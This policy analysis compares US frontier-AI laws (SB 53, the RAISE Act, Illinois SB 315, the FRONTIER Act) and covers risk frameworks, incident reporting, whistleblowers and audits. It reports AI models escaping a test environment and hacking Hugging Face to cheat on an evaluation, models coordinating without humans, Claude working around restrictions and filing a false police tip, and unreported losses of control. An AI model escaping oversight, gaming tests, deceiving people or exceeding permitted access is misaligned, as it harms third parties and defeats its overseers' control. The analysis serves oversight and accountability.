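Coggins and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires, which it only encourages, and which it allows. They concluded that it does not guarantee any particular practice for reducing risk, and that it lets the chief executive approve the release of very dangerous systems. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This threshold is far higher than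 the one in SB 53, so a plan based only on OpenAI's definition could fail to cover a disaster that killed 500 people.

These studies grade documents, and a company can behave better or worse than its document. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined conduct. It scored 16 companies on eight promises made in 2023, which were broader than risk frameworks. The average score was 53 percent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83 percent. On securing model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. The study could count only what companies had disclosed, so a company with excellent but undisclosed security would also have scored zero. Still, the result suggests that outsiders could verify little about weight security before the laws made it a required topic.

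### Frameworks that companies have loosened

Companies have already revised their frameworks in ways that gave them more discretion. OpenAI's April 2025 revision removed persuasion from the risks OpenAI tracked most closely. It also added a clause that allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, but the clause still makes its commitment depend partly on the behaviour of its least careful competitor.

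In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for the model. The standard no longer required protection against theft by some insiders with access to the company's systems. The change may have been reasonable, since stopping a skilled and trusted employee is very hard, but critics of self-written thresholds worry about developers making such changes just before a standard applies.

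Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its original policy had committed it to stop training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. The third version dropped that unilateral promise and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping would help nobody if competitors carried on. The argument is respectable, but any developer can use it against almost any burdensome promise. A mandatory rule for every developer would address it better than a voluntary framework can.

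Some revisions have expanded a framework. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI downgraded persuasion in its own.

SB 53 would not have prevented any of these changes. If the companies had made them to a statutory framework, the law would have required them to publish a justification within 30 days. They already gave public reasons for much of what they did. In practice, the rule stops a company from changing its promises without telling the public.

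### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bars the company from releasing a model rated "high" for a tracked risk until it has put safeguards in place, as Fortune (2026) reported when GPT-5.3-Codex came out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the model as the first to reach that rating for cybersecurity. But OpenAI said in its safety report that it was treating the model as high-risk without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

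The Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed about which safeguards the rating triggered. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project read the framework as requiring protections against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place. OpenAI replied that these protections were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts that this model lacked such autonomy.

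OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the text ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have fixed them before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy, since an earlier, less capable model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

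The allegation is plausible but unproven. Nolan reported that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A court would first have to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex passed the compute threshold for a frontier model, then interpret a framework that OpenAI wrote for itself. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. If courts accept a developer's reading whenever the text allows it, developers can use vague wording as a defence.

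The statute's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not a failure to comply. This helps the state, because a developer that broke its own framework would not clearly be excused for having honestly misread it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California took official action over a different matter. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena, and the state was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with its laws. Bonta sued on November 16.

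The facts fall squarely within the scope of a risk framework, since SB 53 requires one to address models that circumvent oversight during internal use. Yet the first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice, including breaches of other statutes. However, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state had found the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for an incident report.

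The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while experimenting with its models, and that it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company assured the public that such tests were strictly controlled. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the filing, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

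OpenAI responded that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The company also pointed to its strengthened safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack.

The older laws suit the state's case better than SB 53 does. To prove a breach of the framework duty, California would have to show that OpenAI broke a specific promise in its framework. Under nuisance law, it can argue that the testing was too dangerous, regardless of what OpenAI promised.

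## Reports on models, internal use and safety incidents

The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act require developers to report publicly when they release a model, confidentially every quarter on models they use internally, and quickly after a critical safety incident. California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers. The incident rules are the weakest part of the state laws because their definitions are too narrow to cover the attack on Hugging Face, which led to a state lawsuit and a Senate hearing.

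### Transparency reports at release

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must list basic facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the long document that leading developers usually publish with a new model, meets the requirement if it covers these items.

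New York and Illinois copied these rules almost word for word. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act also require the risk summaries to be machine-readable, which should make it easier for researchers to compare models. None of these laws requires a developer to publish the report before releasing the model, so outsiders may first read about a danger on the day of release.

The duty depends on what counts as deployment. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count, so a developer could describe a long preview for selected customers as an evaluation. The U.S. House of Representatives text also lets a developer that keeps a release confidential for security reasons delay the public report until it releases the model more widely. The developer must still send the report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security by the time of the confidential release.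 This exception would let a developer give a model with strong hacking capabilities to software companies first, so they could fix their products. But it has no time limit, so a developer could provide a model to customers confidentially for years without publishing a report.

The states largely let the developer decide which changes to an existing model require a new report, but its risk framework must explain how it decides. The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new risk assessment, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Further training that made a model much better at biology would not clearly fit this definition, although the developer might have to treat the result as a new model. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write more detailed criteria.

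### What developers can redact

State law lets a developer redact what it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the text it removed for five years. It does not have to send the states the unredacted version, so an official who suspected that a redaction hid something embarrassing would have to demand the text, probably by subpoena.

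The FRONTIER Act would give the government more information than the state laws do, but could leave the public with less. A developer would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of any document it redacted, and justify each redaction in the published version. But the bill would also allow redactions that protect the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", a ground that is not in the state laws. Since a risk framework mostly describes such mechanisms, a developer could try to redact most of it.

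The Under Secretary could set standards for justifying redactions. The bill has a procedure for overruling redactions in reports by licensed verifiers, but not in developers' own reports. Extending that procedure to developers' reports would be a simple fix.

### Models that stay inside the company

Developers don't have to publish a transparency report on a model they never release. This gap matters more as companies keep more of their strongest models internal. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 24, 2026), Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to the article, many employees no longer believe the strongest ones can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models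 for internal use only.

The article relies on insiders' accounts, so it is better evidence of what staff believe than of what the models can do. But OpenAI has publicly acknowledged a similar problem. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had paused some internal work on Astra, then an unreleased model, until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI thought Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own.

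Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but the model can still escape, thieves can steal its weights, and employees can misuse it. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The laws give developers a small incentive to keep models internal, because developers must tell the public about the risks only when they release a model.

Every three months, large developers must send the government a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They can propose a different schedule, but under New York's and Illinois's laws and the FRONTIER Act, the agency must agree to it. California requires only that the schedule be reasonable and that the developer tell the state what it is.

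The summaries are useful but can arrive late. A developer that began using a dangerous model in early January could wait until the end of March to report it, and by then might have used the model to help build its successor. The laws also do not specify how detailed a summary must be. California requires a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that made no assessments that quarter could argue that it did not have to send one. A better rule would require a short notice before a developer began extensive internal use of a model more capable than any it had released.

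The public will not see the summaries. All three states exempt them from public records requests, and the FRONTIER Act has developers submit them confidentially. This is sensible because an honest summary might describe weaknesses that an attacker could use. But it means the public depends on officials to understand the summaries and act on them.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The states define a critical safety incident in the same way, as any of the following:

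- unauthorized access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The last category excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

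The FRONTIER Act removes the injury conditions from the first and third categories. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the Act would require a report within 72 hours, while state law would not require one until somebody was hurt. The federal wording is better because a theft report is meant to help the government respond before anyone uses the model to cause harm.

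| | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Under Secretary; state attorneys general who opt in |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or having facts that support a reasonable belief | Having facts that support a reasonable belief | Having facts that support a reasonable belief |
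| Theft of weights or loss of control without injury | No report | No report | No report | Report |
| First annual summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2028 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all four require the developer to tell law enforcement or, under the state laws, another suitable authority within 24 hours.

According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed the same 15-day deadline as California and would have required a report only when an incident had definitely occurred. In a late concession to legislative leaders, she accepted New York's 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief standard.

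A reporting deadline's starting point can matter more than its length. Suppose engineers find strong evidence of an incident on March 1 and confirm it on March 20. In Illinois, the report would be due by March 4. In California, a company that treated confirmation as discovery could wait until April 4. New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026) is less clear than the Illinois law because it sets the deadline at 72 hours from a determination "or" 72 hours from learning the facts. A company could argue that it may choose the later date, though legislators surely didn't intend that.

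Short deadlines produce some incomplete reports, but the laws let developers amend them. The initial report is short. The states ask for the date of the incident, a plain description of it, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

Every frontier developer must report incidents, but under California's law and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, only large developers face penalties for failing to do so. The FRONTIER Act's penalties would apply to every frontier developer.

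### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack began while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse cyber tasks, according to a company statement quoted by Common Dreams. The models reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on the test. Fortune also reported that they worked together through message boards with no human involved.

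Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, describing more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED. OpenAI said a few days later that its models were responsible. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar escapes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Of the state laws, only California's was in force, and the state concluded that the attack did not meet its reporting threshold. The Institute for Law & AI found it "far from clear" whether the laws required a report, noting that three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm. Nobody reported a death or injury, and the damage was far below a billion dollars.

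There was a reasonable case for a report under the remaining category, deception. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, so the exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception probably does not apply. Models that leave their test environment to find the answers are also plausibly deceiving their developer. But the statute does not define "deceptive techniques", and OpenAI could reply that breaking through a barrier is different from deceiving the people who built it, and that cheating on a test is not the same as evading monitoring.

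A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is fair, since reporting a stolen laptop, for example, doesn't require a special AI law. But such a law should cover an AI model that escapes its developer and attacks another company.

New York's and Illinois's laws use the same definition, so they would not have helped even if they had been in force. Under the FRONTIER Act, the attack would very probably have counted as a loss of control if at least one of the models passed the compute threshold. OpenAI would then have had 72 hours to report it after having good reason to believe its models were responsible.

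OpenAI disclosed this attack within days anyway, so a legal duty to report it might not have revealed it much sooner. Such a duty could have mattered more for the dozens of other losses of control that, according to California's lawsuit, OpenAI had not made public. If "loss of control" has its ordinary meaning, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report on each one that involved a frontier model.

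The bill does not define that phrase, however. If a model left its test environment for ten minutes before an engineer shut it down, the developer might say that it never lost control of the model. The Under Secretary should specify that any unauthorised action on a system outside the company counts, however brief. This would produce more reports of minor events, but those reports are valuable because they show which safeguards are failing before a failure causes serious harm. The Institute for Law & AI argues that evidence from real incidents could also help settle political and factual disagreements about AI.

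OpenAI voluntarily gave outside investigators access, but Mission Local reported that the investigators agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly given what it knew and when it knew it. A statutory incident report might not answer that question either, because it has to contain so little. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web.

### Claude's actions on real websites

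Anthropic reported on October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

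In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's October article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

No state law would have required a report about the tip. It injured nobody, and the model deceived the police rather than its developer. The FRONTIER Act might have covered it as a loss of control, but only if Haiku 4.5 were a frontier model. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, so training this one probably took far fewer than 10^26 operations. California and Illinois encourage but do not require developers to report incidents involving models below that threshold.

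Even a law that covered the tip would not have prevented most of the delay. Every deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe it happened, so a company that does not check its logs for two months has not missed a deadline, and one that monitors its models closely will have more to report. A risk framework must explain how the developer identifies incidents, but the developer decides how often to look. Requiring developers to promptly review what their models do on outside websites would fix this at modest cost, since software can do most of the checking.

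The laws also do not require a developer to tell the victim. Even if Anthropic had filed reports in California, New York and Illinois, the Philadelphia police might still have known nothing about the tip. The 24-hour rule could have required a call to the police only if the tip had put somebody in imminent danger. Companies that suffer data breaches commonly have to notify the people affected, and AI developers should have a similar duty when their models interfere with someone else's systems.

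### The proposal to add containment rules

Reporting a model's escape does not prevent further escapes. Representative Subramanyam wants to add explicit guidelines to the FRONTIER Act for keeping a model within the systems its developer has assigned to it. He explained in Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) that the bill currently assumes developers will contain their models and encourages third parties to check. On August 10, he joined other lawmakers in a letter asking OpenAI for more information about the escape. He was still seeking advice on how to write containment into law.

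His concern is justified, because the bill has no separate item on models escaping containment. It requires a framework to cover the security of model weights, but that mostly concerns people gaining unauthorized access. Adding an item on containment would be easy, but it would leave the developer to decide what containment requires.

Detailed technical rules would be stronger but could become outdated as models learn to defeat particular barriers. Some basic rules would probably last, such as one requiring developers to keep tests of hacking ability off the open internet unless someone is monitoring the tests and can stop them immediately. Such a rule would make some tests less realistic, because an agent built to use the web behaves differently without it. That loss of realism seems acceptable for models whose safeguards the developer has deliberately weakened. Anthropic gave up more realism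 in October when it took all its internal evaluations off the live internet.

### Employees who report dangers

When a developer does not report a danger, an employee may be the only person who can. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

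SB 53 bars a developer from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share the disclosures every quarter with officers and directors, except any the employee has accused.

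Covered employees have strong protection. An employee who sues has to show only that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons. The rules apply to foundation models of any size, so an employee who warned of a catastrophic risk from a model below the 10^26 threshold would also be protected.

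However, SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who noticed that agents were escaping would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. That law may not help if the conduct is dangerous but legal, which could be the case for an escape that falls outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. SB 53 also does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators.

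According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois has similar whistleblower protections and lets employees use the Attorney General's workplace hotline. New York's RAISE Act and the federal FRONTIER Act have no whistleblower provisions. The omission is particularly serious in the FRONTIER Act because the bill relies on confidential summaries of internal use that only the company's staff could recognise as incomplete.

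## Annual audits of whether a developer follows its framework

Employees see only part of what their company does, and many will not risk their careers to report what they see. An outside auditor can ask to see the company's records. Illinois will be the first state to require an outside audit. Legislators in Congress and New York have proposed similar audits, while the EU relies on outsiders to test the models.

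### The Illinois audit from start to finish

The audit requirement applies to large frontier developers from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The Illinois General Assembly text requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor, but it sets no deadline for finishing the audit and doesn't specify which months the audit must cover. A developer that hired an auditor in autumn 2028 and received the report the following spring would probably comply, so the first public report might not appear until 2029. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers run a trial audit before the law requires one.

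The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists, but only if it has worked with such people before. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result, although the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

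The developer must provide all materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the law. The developer can impose security limits to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. For example, it can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking.

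Such limits make sense for a document that explains how a model's safeguards against bioweapons requests work. But auditors normally keep working papers so that another auditor can check how they reached each conclusion, and they cannot produce those papers without taking notes. A reasonable compromise would let the auditor take full notes that stay sealed at the developer's office.

The auditor's report must contain seven items:

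1. whether the developer has substantially complied;
2. any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance;
3. a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given named senior staff the power to carry out its obligations;
4. the people who worked on the audit;
5. the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts its staff have;
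6. the methods it used and the kind of information it reviewed;
7. the signature of the lead auditor, certifying the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

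The developer redacts the report, and officials who ask for it are entitled only to the redacted version. This is a weakness because Illinois can fine a company for breaking its own framework. A list of material deviations is therefore close to a list of things the Attorney General could sue over, which gives the developer a motive to redact as much of it as the law allows. The Attorney General could presumably demand the full report in an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one.

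### Compliance with the law or with the framework

The Illinois act requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10, which covers the framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal use, misleading statements and redactions. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in Section 15, and the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. An auditor who found that a developer had missed the 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident might not have to mention it, unless the developer had promised in its framework to meet the deadline. Latham & Watkins and Levi and colleagues both describe the audit more broadly, as a check of compliance with the whole act.

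The omission of incident reports from Illinois's audit may be a drafting error. The state will let a developer follow a federal law instead of its own, but only if the federal law requires audits of risk assessments and incident reporting "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, so legislators seem to have believed that their audit covered incident reports.

Section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act copies most of the Illinois audit, often word for word, but the auditor would check only whether the developer had complied with its framework. If a developer's framework omitted internal use, which the law requires it to cover, an Illinois auditor would have to report a deviation from Section 10, while an auditor under the federal bill could find that the developer had fully complied with its framework. The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in to receive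 reports under the bill, could still sue over the omission, but the audit would not necessarily reveal it.

The U.S. House of Representatives text gives the auditor better access, covering records, personnel and systems and requiring that access be timely, while Illinois mentions only "materials". An auditor can learn a lot by asking an engineer how a test was really run, or by reading the logs instead of a slide that summarises them. Illinois's wording is broad enough to include logs, but a developer could argue that it excludes interviews.

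### New York's proposal to accredit verifiers

Two identical New York bills, S10373 (New York State Senate, 2026) and A11636 (New York State Assembly, 2026), would add a yearly check to the RAISE Act. Senator Gounardes introduced the Senate bill in May 2026, and the Assembly bill went to that chamber's science and technology committee on July 29. If the bills don't pass before the legislature's two-year term ends in December, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January.

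Until 2029, the bills would let a developer hire any verifier, with no test of competence, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. By July 1, 2028, the state's AI office would have to write rules for accrediting verifiers, based on their expertise in both corporate compliance and model safety and on how they handle conflicts of interest. From January 1, 2029, developers could use only accredited verifiers, and the office could withdraw accreditation.

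The verifier would check compliance with the framework and three further matters:

- where the framework needs more clarity or detail for anyone to judge compliance;
- whether the developer's redactions were lawful;
- whether what the developer told the public or the government about catastrophic risk conflicts with the verifier's findings.

These are useful additions. The first lets the verifier criticise vague promises, and the third would catch a company that described its testing more favourably in public than its records justify.

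| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) | New York S10373 and A11636 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor checks | Section 10 of the law, including the framework | The framework | The framework, its clarity, redactions and outside statements |
| Who may do it | A competent third party with no financial interest | The same | Any third party with no financial stake; accredited verifiers only from 2029 |
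| Guaranteed access | Necessary materials | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | Necessary materials; regulator sets the level of access |
| What the public gets | Summary and redacted report from the developer, within 30 days | The same | Summary from the verifier, within 60 days |
| What government gets | Redacted report | Unredacted copy of anything the developer redacts | Unredacted report on request |

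New York would not require anyone to publish the report itself, so the public would have less to read. But the verifier would write and publish the summary, so the developer could not play down an unfavorable finding in it.

### External evaluators in the EU

The EU's Code of Practice has no equivalent of the Illinois audit. Providers that sign the Code review their own adherence to their frameworks at least once a year. The Code's main requirement for outside involvement is that independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to the provider's own tests. These evaluators need expertise in the risk and experience testing models. They look mainly at what the model can do rather than at the company's conduct, which is an auditor's main concern.

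A provider can skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already gone through the full process. The second is when it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

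Without the second exception, a shortage of evaluators could block the release of a safe model, but a provider that offers poor terms may well find no evaluator and so qualify for it. Illinois has no such exception, so a developer that cannot find a competent auditor in 2028 will break the law even if it tries hard. Regulators there may have to tolerate some weak auditors in the first year.

### How an auditor reaches a conclusion

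An auditor judges evidence against a set of criteria. In a financial audit these are accounting standards that apply to every company, but in a framework audit the developer wrote most of them. An auditor can check a commitment such as "We will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons before we release it", but no evidence could show that a developer broke a commitment such as "We will take a proportionate approach to testing". International standards for this kind of work tell practitioners to decline a job that lacks suitable criteria. But if every careful auditor declined, the developer would still need an audit and would have to hire a careless one.

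The auditor then gathers evidence, such as test logs, minutes of the meeting that approved a release, and interviews with attendees. Logs that staff cannot edit are better evidence than a memo written after the auditor contacted the developer.

Auditors rarely check every record. Suppose a framework requires a signed risk review before staff start using any new version of a model, and the developer produced 400 new versions last year. The auditor picks 59 at random and finds a review for each. If 20 of the 400 had lacked a review, a sample that size would have missed all 20 only about 4 percent of the time, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 5 percent. But if just one version lacked a review, the sample had an 85 percent chance of missing it.

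A failure rate below 5 percent, which is acceptable for expense claims, is less reassuring in these audits because the one missing review might concern the company's most dangerous model. Auditors should therefore check every decision about the most capable models, of which there are few, and sample only routine decisions.

A deviation is material if it could change what a reasonable reader would think or do. Financial auditors often start from a figure such as 5 percent of pre-tax profit, but there is no comparable figure for a late safety test. The Illinois law has auditors determine whether a developer has "substantially complied" and which deviations were "material", but it defines neither term. Developers are required to comply, not just to substantially comply, so a developer could pass its audit and still have broken the law.

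The last question is whether the auditor must give reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence. The auditor tests records and controls in depth and gives a positive opinion, such as "the company complied in all material respects". For limited assurance, the auditor mostly asks questions and reviews the documents broadly, and concludes only that they found nothing to suggest a breach.

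None of the American texts specifies a level of assurance. Illinois requires audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards", which in the US usually means the rules for full audits of financial statements, so the natural reading is that it requires reasonable assurance. The FRONTIER Act refers more loosely to accepted "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". Limited assurance is cheaper, but readers who saw the word "audit" on a limited-assurance report would expect more work than the auditor had done. The regulations could settle this with a sentence stating which level is required.

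### Strict promises and loose ones

An audit's result depends heavily on what the framework promises, as two hypothetical developers show. The first promises to test every three months whether its best model can help make biological weapons, and to restrict access to the model if a test is late. It completes four rounds of tests during the year, but one is five days late and the company forgets to restrict access in the meantime. The second developer promises to test its models "at appropriate intervals" and to take the results into account. It tests once, in January, and releases two more models without testing them.

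The first developer's audit report lists two deviations. The second developer's report is clean, although the company knows much less about its own models.

Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished a round of evaluations three days later than its Responsible Scaling Policy required, and judged that the delay posed little risk. Under the Illinois law, an auditor would have to decide whether such a delay was material and, if so, explain it. A good explanation would make clear that three days hardly mattered. But many people will read only the summary, and the company's lawyers may conclude that the company should promise less next time.

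The New York bills would help because they would require the verifier to point out that nobody can judge compliance with "appropriate intervals". In Illinois, an auditor can recommend better ways of "ensuring compliance", but that wording does not clearly invite recommendations for stricter promises. For the largest companies, the FRONTIER Act would leave that judgment to a licensed verifier.

A clean audit report is still useful, because outsiders otherwise have little way of knowing whether a company keeps its promises. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an auditor could have checked whether OpenAI's staff had adopted their interpretation of the framework before the release or only after the complaint. But the report would be poor evidence that the model was safe, and no evidence about models that the framework did not cover, which could include powerful ones trained with less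 than 10^26 operations.

### Who could do the work by 2028

Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify as auditors under Illinois's requirements in the short term. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence. The firm suggests considering companies that already audit cybersecurity or algorithms, or that carry out SOC 2 examinations. In these examinations, an accountant reports on how well a service company protects its customers' data.

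Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, agrees that the work needs both kinds of expertise and that neither alone is enough to assess every part of an AI system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and would gain from a larger market and from rules that keep out cheaper rivals. The article also describes an early attempt to combine the two skills. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, offer a SOC 2 examination together with technical tests of agents, repeated every quarter. This product is for businesses that sell agents and is very different from an audit of a plan for catastrophic risk, but it shows that accountants and technical testers can divide the work.

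By 2028, accounting or cybersecurity firms will most likely lead these audits and hire a few safety specialists. The shortage of specialists may be less of a problem because only a handful of companies will need an audit. However, many of the best specialists work for those companies or have recently left them.

Some of these auditors will get practice before Illinois's duty begins. On September 29, 2026, the White House and six companies agreed to an AI safety accord, which *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) described as a continuation of self-regulation. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audits. The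 companies' minimum internal standards for safety controls are not due until January 31, so the auditors may have little to audit when they start.

The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai warns that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) also calls for rules, partly to protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both commentaries come from the audit industry, but the concern is sound. If the first audits are cheap and shallow, developers can cite them as a precedent when they negotiate the audits that Illinois requires.

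Researchers worked through many of these choices before legislators did. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) covers who should carry out such reviews, what information reviewers should use, how they should judge compliance, what they should publish, when reviews should take place and how the findings should affect a company's decisions. For each question, it sets out minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive options. Homewood and colleagues thought reviews could improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but also saw costs, risks to information security and possible damage to a company's reputation.

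Illinois's law covers most of these questions but not the last. A developer must publish a damning audit report, but nothing in the audit provisions requires it to correct the problem before releasing another model. Whether it did so would depend on its own judgment or on the Attorney General's threat to sue.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for AI companies. The lowest is a time-limited audit, and the highest is continuous verification that could withstand a company's attempts to deceive the auditor. The Illinois audit is nearer the lowest level, which is probably the right place to start because hardly anyone could provide the highest by 2028.

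### Late audits and missing records

One objection to annual audits is that they come too late. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. Annual audits do allow long delays. If a developer skipped a test in January 2028, the public might not learn of it until early 2029, by which time the company would probably have replaced the model.

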